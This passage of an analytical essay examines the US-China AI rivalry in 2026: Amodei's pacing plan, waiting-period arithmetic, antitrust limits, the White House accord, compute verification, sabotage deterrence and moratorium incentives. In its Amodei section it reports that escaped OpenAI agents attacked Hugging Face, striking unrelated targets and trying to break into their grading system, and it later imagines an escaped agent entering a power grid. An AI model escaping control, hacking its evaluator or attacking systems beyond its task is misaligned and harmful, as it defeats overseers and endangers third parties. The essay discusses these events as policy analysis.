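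Rendall and colleagues think deliberate war is less likely than this reasoning implies. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But that disbelief could also lead officials to ignore the risk of losing control of AI.

They worry more about miscalculation. A state under pressure to decide quickly might let AI control nuclear launches, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. A state could also enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already broken into its weapons systems, so that both sides expected to win. This version of the argument is harder to dismiss because these dangers could arise even if no state gained a decisive advantage. But the dangers depend on how governments deploy AI, so a state could reduce them by keeping AI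 away from nuclear weapons while still competing hard elsewhere.

### Which parts of the rivalry are an arms race

Any part of the rivalry counts as an arms race only if both states are building up military strength in response to each other, with no agreed end. Work on the most capable models doesn't meet this test. Private companies do most of it, customers pay for much of it, and China's government does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. At most it is a technology race that one government has declared and the other has not clearly joined. Even Dodge and Hochberg call the contest an industrial competition over chips, skilled people and energy, and deny that AI is a class of weapons.

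The United States and China do respond to each other in the contest over chips. American controls led China to promote its own technology, and Chinese successes led some in Washington to demand tighter controls. But these measures mostly deny supplies to a rival and add no weapons, so "economic warfare" describes them better than "arms race". AI Plus fits the definition of an arms race least, because using AI in a Chinese hospital, for example, doesn't threaten anyone.

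Cyber operations and autonomous weapons come closest to an arms race. Both are military or can quickly become so, neither has a natural end point, and a better attack in either creates a need for a better defence. It is harder to show that the two countries are responding to each other, because states conceal their cyber operations and both countries are also learning about drones from the war in Ukraine. An arms race in these two fields is likely and may already have begun. It doesn't require superhuman AI, though AI that finds software flaws better than any person gives both countries a reason to speed up the race.

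## What could keep better AI from causing a race

A developer or state that races out of fear would slow down if it could be sure that its rivals were slowing down too. Most of the restraints that companies and governments discussed in 2026 are meant to provide that assurance. If a developer or state would benefit from racing no matter what its rivals did, assurance wouldn't be enough, and only a law that binds everyone or a threat to deny it the benefits of winning could restrain it.

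### Amodei's plan for pacing

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked for help with this problem before their bosses did. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, though they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

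In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed the most detailed plan so far. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Two developments in 2026 persuaded him that extra time had become useful. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Then OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face. They acted as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could hijack computers across the whole internet. He argued that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

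The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order.

| Step | Who has to agree | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with the access of an employee | Each company by itself | Anthropic has started; OpenAI has promised to follow |
| Common safety standards and limits on speed | Companies and governments in democracies | A voluntary American accord, without a speed limit |
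| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States, China and others | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |

The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. A rival could believe a company's promise to slow down if someone independent was in a position to see it broken, though the evaluators wouldn't slow anyone down by themselves. Detection matters a lot in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restraint lasts only if hidden progress is discovered soon enough.

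In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

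Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. Investors may not mind a careful company, or they may have thought two weeks was too short to matter.

### What a waiting period costs

A company that waits can still use its previous model for research, so it loses only the extra speed that the new one would have provided. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days sets the company back by

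w × (1 − 1/s)

days of work at the new speed.

| Research speed with the new model | Setback from 14 days | Setback from 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old speed | 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 72 days |

A waiting period therefore slows AI progress only a little while AI is a modest help to researchers, and much more once each model greatly speeds up work on the next. This is a sensible design, because the rule is meant for the second situation, but that is also when the temptation to break it is greatest.

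The wait also has a loophole, because somebody has to decide when a model counts as new. A company could begin the 14-day wait with an early version and keep training it in the meantime, or improve its old model in steps too small to trigger the rule.

### Who supports pacing and who doesn't

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Their leaders meant different things by it. Sam Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. OpenAI has also taken a costlier step, putting off going public this year while it works on safety.

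Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Musk had earlier suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each new model, since they have the necessary skill and a reason to keep one another honest. But they also have a reason to exaggerate a rival's faults, and they would learn a good deal about its model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. The industry would probably fund it, so that it could afford skilled staff and enough computing power for large tests. But American law requires most stockbrokers to belong to that authority, and an AI body without a similar legal requirement could lose any member that disliked its findings.

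Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that every company already has a reason to move at a safe pace, because it faces "significant liability" for harm. Liability does discourage small accidents, but it deters less as the possible damage grows beyond what a company owns, because the company can't pay for the rest. If an AI system caused $10 trillion of damage, Anthropic's entire first-day market value of $1.75 trillion would cover less than a fifth of it.

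Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. He also opposes a federal law that would stop American states from passing stricter rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but doubts the plan's premise that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, companies could follow the plan and still build AI they can't control.

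### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint promise to delay better models looks a lot like such an agreement. A good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied that competitors can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition is harmful.

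Under that reasoning, companies can slow down separately, and they can generally publish safety research and develop common tests too. The legal danger begins when they agree on how fast to develop AI, which is the form of coordination that would do most to end a race. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. But Altman said OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

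*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and argues for a different structure for safety talks until Washington shows real leadership. The suspicion is reasonable, because executives who may lawfully meet to discuss when to release models could easily discuss prices too, and outsiders would struggle to tell a delay for safety from a delay that protects profits. A law that set the same speed limit for every frontier developer would avoid this problem, since companies would not need to make a deal with each other, but Congress has not yet passed one.

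### Does pacing help China or protect the leaders?

The most common objection is that an American slowdown would let China take the lead. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens America's chances of doing either. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a rule requiring owners to be able to withdraw dangerous models would in effect ban the most capable open ones.

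Leavy has identified a real drawback to withholding open-weight models. If American companies release none and Chinese companies continue, more of the world will build on Chinese technology. But download counts measure popularity, and automated systems may download the same model many times. A country can dominate the open-weight market without having the kind of AI that would alarm a rival's military.

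Whether pacing would end the United States' lead depends partly on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead, produces three new generations of models a year and waits 90 days each time, while its Chinese rival never waits. If each new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, the waits shorten the lead by about 45 days a year, and it lasts around four years. If each model doubles the speed, the lead shrinks by about 135 days a year and is gone in 16 months. The rival might catch up more slowly than this, because a follower that copies the leader has less to copy when the leader slows down.

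Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. The figures support this for the early stages of self-improvement, but not for an explosive stage unless China also slows down or chip controls hold it back. He relies on both, and supports three bills that would tighten American restrictions.

Other critics, including Karpf, suspect that pacing would protect the companies now in front. Amodei says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a rule that leaves everyone's position unchanged suits whoever is first. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed slower, more deliberate development but said that a handful of companies must not control it.

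How serious this is depends on the details. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models slows the leader and gives others time to catch up, so it does little to entrench the leader. Expensive audits favor the leader if small companies have to pay for them too. Lawmakers could exempt any developer whose models are well behind the best, but they would need a way to tell when a developer no longer qualified.

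### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who will assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to work to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord also covers internal controls and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

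In December the administration added deadlines, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The month between the two deadlines may give auditors time to prepare, but until the standards are issued, each company and its auditor can largely decide what counts as a good result.

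The accord slightly weakens one incentive to cut back on testing, which is the fear that the expense will put a company at a disadvantage. If all six companies pay for audits, none of them is at a disadvantage to the others for doing so. The signatories can also cite the accord when a customer or investor asks why a release is late.

It leaves the incentive to be first unchanged, so it fails to slow the race in Gan's model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On the same day, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly. An auditor may find that a model works as the company intended even if the company intended it to speed up AI research as much as possible.

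The accord is also voluntary. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, which could give the accord some force, but he named no members. Public opinion may also add some pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

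### Agreements between states

Trump had met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, days earlier. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next meeting was due by November.

An incident channel would let the American and Chinese governments tell each other about AI accidents. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might take it for an attack. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help both sides stop the agent. Neither government would have to slow its developers down to use the channel, which is probably why they could agree on it while competing.

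The same feature limits how much the channel can do to prevent a race. Berkowitz adds that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. A government may also decline to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A caller who admits that an AI system escaped also reveals that the system exists and roughly what it can do.

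ABC News reports that Amodei ranks further agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next would require testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country with enough to deter the other.

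The order is plausible, and it runs roughly from the agreement that would do least to stop a race to the one that would do most. Neither country gains much from letting strangers make biological weapons, so both would give up very little by banning it. A speed limit would restrain what each country fears most in the other, so each would want proof that the other was complying.

Military agreements follow a similar pattern. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No leader is eager to give up that decision, so the promise was easy to make, but it is still valuable if it keeps a frightened government from automating its launches.

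Autonomous weapons are harder to restrict because armies want them. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for them. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Two years is a long time given how fast AI is improving, and both armies in Ukraine will keep improving their drones while the experts write. If the weapons are in wide use before there is a rule, states will have to be persuaded to give them up, which is harder than persuading them not to start.

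### What verification would have to measure

Cold War treaties worked partly because satellites could count missile silos. The one comparable target in AI is the computing power used for training. Suppose a treaty banned any training run of more than 10^26 operations. A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40 percent of that in practice, so a run at the limit would take about 2.9 million chip-days.

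| Chips in use | Time to reach the limit | Approximate power demand |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 month | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 10 months | 14 megawatts |
| 3,000 | 2.6 years | 4 megawatts |

A state that cheated in a hurry would need as much electricity as a small city for its project, and satellites could find it. A patient state's project would look like many ordinary data centres, so inspectors could catch the hurried state much more easily. Inspections would still be useful in a race, where a violation that takes years may not benefit the state.

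However, computing power is becoming a worse measure. The limit in this example would have permitted most of Anthropic's 2026 models and much of that year's progress. As algorithms improve, inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and watching smaller sites.

They would also need to know what the chips were doing. From outside, a model making practice attempts in reinforcement learning looks much like one serving customers. Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of the training run. Inspectors could later rerun short stretches of the training to check that the records matched the snapshots. This depends on finding nearly all the relevant chips, because a state could do its forbidden training on unregistered ones.

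A limit on self-improvement requires closer access. Inspectors would have to know when a company finished a model, which staff and programs had used it since, and how much it had sped up their work. An evaluator with a company laptop might find this out. But an American company would be very unlikely to give a Chinese inspector the same laptop, because the inspector could take home the methods that keep the company ahead. Chinese companies would have the same worry about American inspectors. The two countries might accept a neutral body, or let each side's evaluators check its own companies and share only the results. The second arrangement is easier to start but requires each government to trust the other's evaluators.

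Limits on autonomous weapons may be the hardest to verify. A drone that waits for a human to approve each target can look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could switch between the two with a software update on the first day of a war.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain racing without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, argue that a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals could start with spying and covert tampering, move to cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

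A government has little reason to rush towards superintelligence if it expects a rival's attack to end its project shortly before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They want governments to make this deterrence more stable by telling each other which projects would provoke an attack, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

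Deterrence by sabotage is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack that it knows has happened, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, so it must recognise the decisive project in time. Jason Ross Arnold makes this criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government may miss a breakthrough in algorithms if it watches only for enormous data centres, and it may start a war over an ordinary commercial product if it reacts to every alarming rumour.

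Sabotage may also not delay AI development for long. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran went on to install many more. An attacker who wrecked a data centre would destroy the chips, but the developer could keep copies of the model and its training methods elsewhere. Chips take a long time to replace, so the attack might still delay the developer by a year. But the developer would learn to build underground and spread its computers out, which would make the next attack harder.

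Defenders of the idea can reply that vague red lines didn't make nuclear deterrence useless, and that a government will hesitate if its rival has a fair chance of sabotaging its project. This is true when a government is deciding whether to start a project, but it is less reassuring in a crisis. If a government thinks its rival is weeks from building the AI and that only bombs can stop it, the arrangement calls for bombing a nuclear power. The threat of sabotage therefore seems more useful as a reason for both sides to negotiate than as a substitute for a treaty.

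### When a moratorium would serve both countries

A moratorium, in which both countries stop work on the most dangerous AI, can be in the interest of governments that care only about themselves. The main condition is that neither gains by cheating. Suppose an effective moratorium is worth 50 to each country and an open race is worth 15, because a race is dangerous. C is what a country could expect from cheating without being caught, after allowing for the danger. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, both go back to an open race. With q as the chance of discovery, cheating is worth 15q + C(1 − q), and honesty is better if

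q > (C − 50)/(C − 15)

| Value of undetected cheating (C) | Chance of discovery that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 40 | None needed |
| 60 | More than 22% |
| 80 | More than 46% |
| 200 | More than 81% |

So verification doesn't have to be perfect. If the AI is so dangerous that a government would expect to do worse by cheating undetected than by keeping to the moratorium, the agreement needs no inspectors. If governments think that secretly winning would bring lasting dominance, inspectors have to catch about four in five cheats. A credible threat of sabotage would help by reducing C.

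Discovery also has to come early. When C = 80, the required chance of discovery rises from 46 to 75 percent if a cheater who is caught keeps a head start worth 40 instead of returning to a level race worth 15.

A country that is well ahead might value an open race at 60 and refuse a moratorium worth only 50. Agreement is easier when the two countries are close, or when neither is sure who leads, but that is also when they most fear being overtaken. The leader might also accept a moratorium that let it keep its existing models and the income from them.

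Any moratorium would become harder to enforce over time. If the computing power needed for a forbidden project fell threefold a year, one that needed 100,000 chips at first would need about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. More countries could then afford to cheat, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites. If ten countries each had an independent 5 percent chance of cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one would cheat that year would be about 40 percent. A moratorium would probably slow improvements in algorithms, but it could hardly stop people from finding them. It is better suited to gaining a few years for safety research than to preventing superintelligence permanently.

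Both governments would also have to believe that racing is dangerous enough to make the moratorium the better choice, and by late 2026 neither was acting as if it did. Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying that whoever wins AI wins, and Chinese authorities have said that American fears are no reason for China to slow down. Amodei himself says that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. A serious accident might change these opinions faster than any argument, but neither government proposed a moratorium in response to the attack on Hugging Face.
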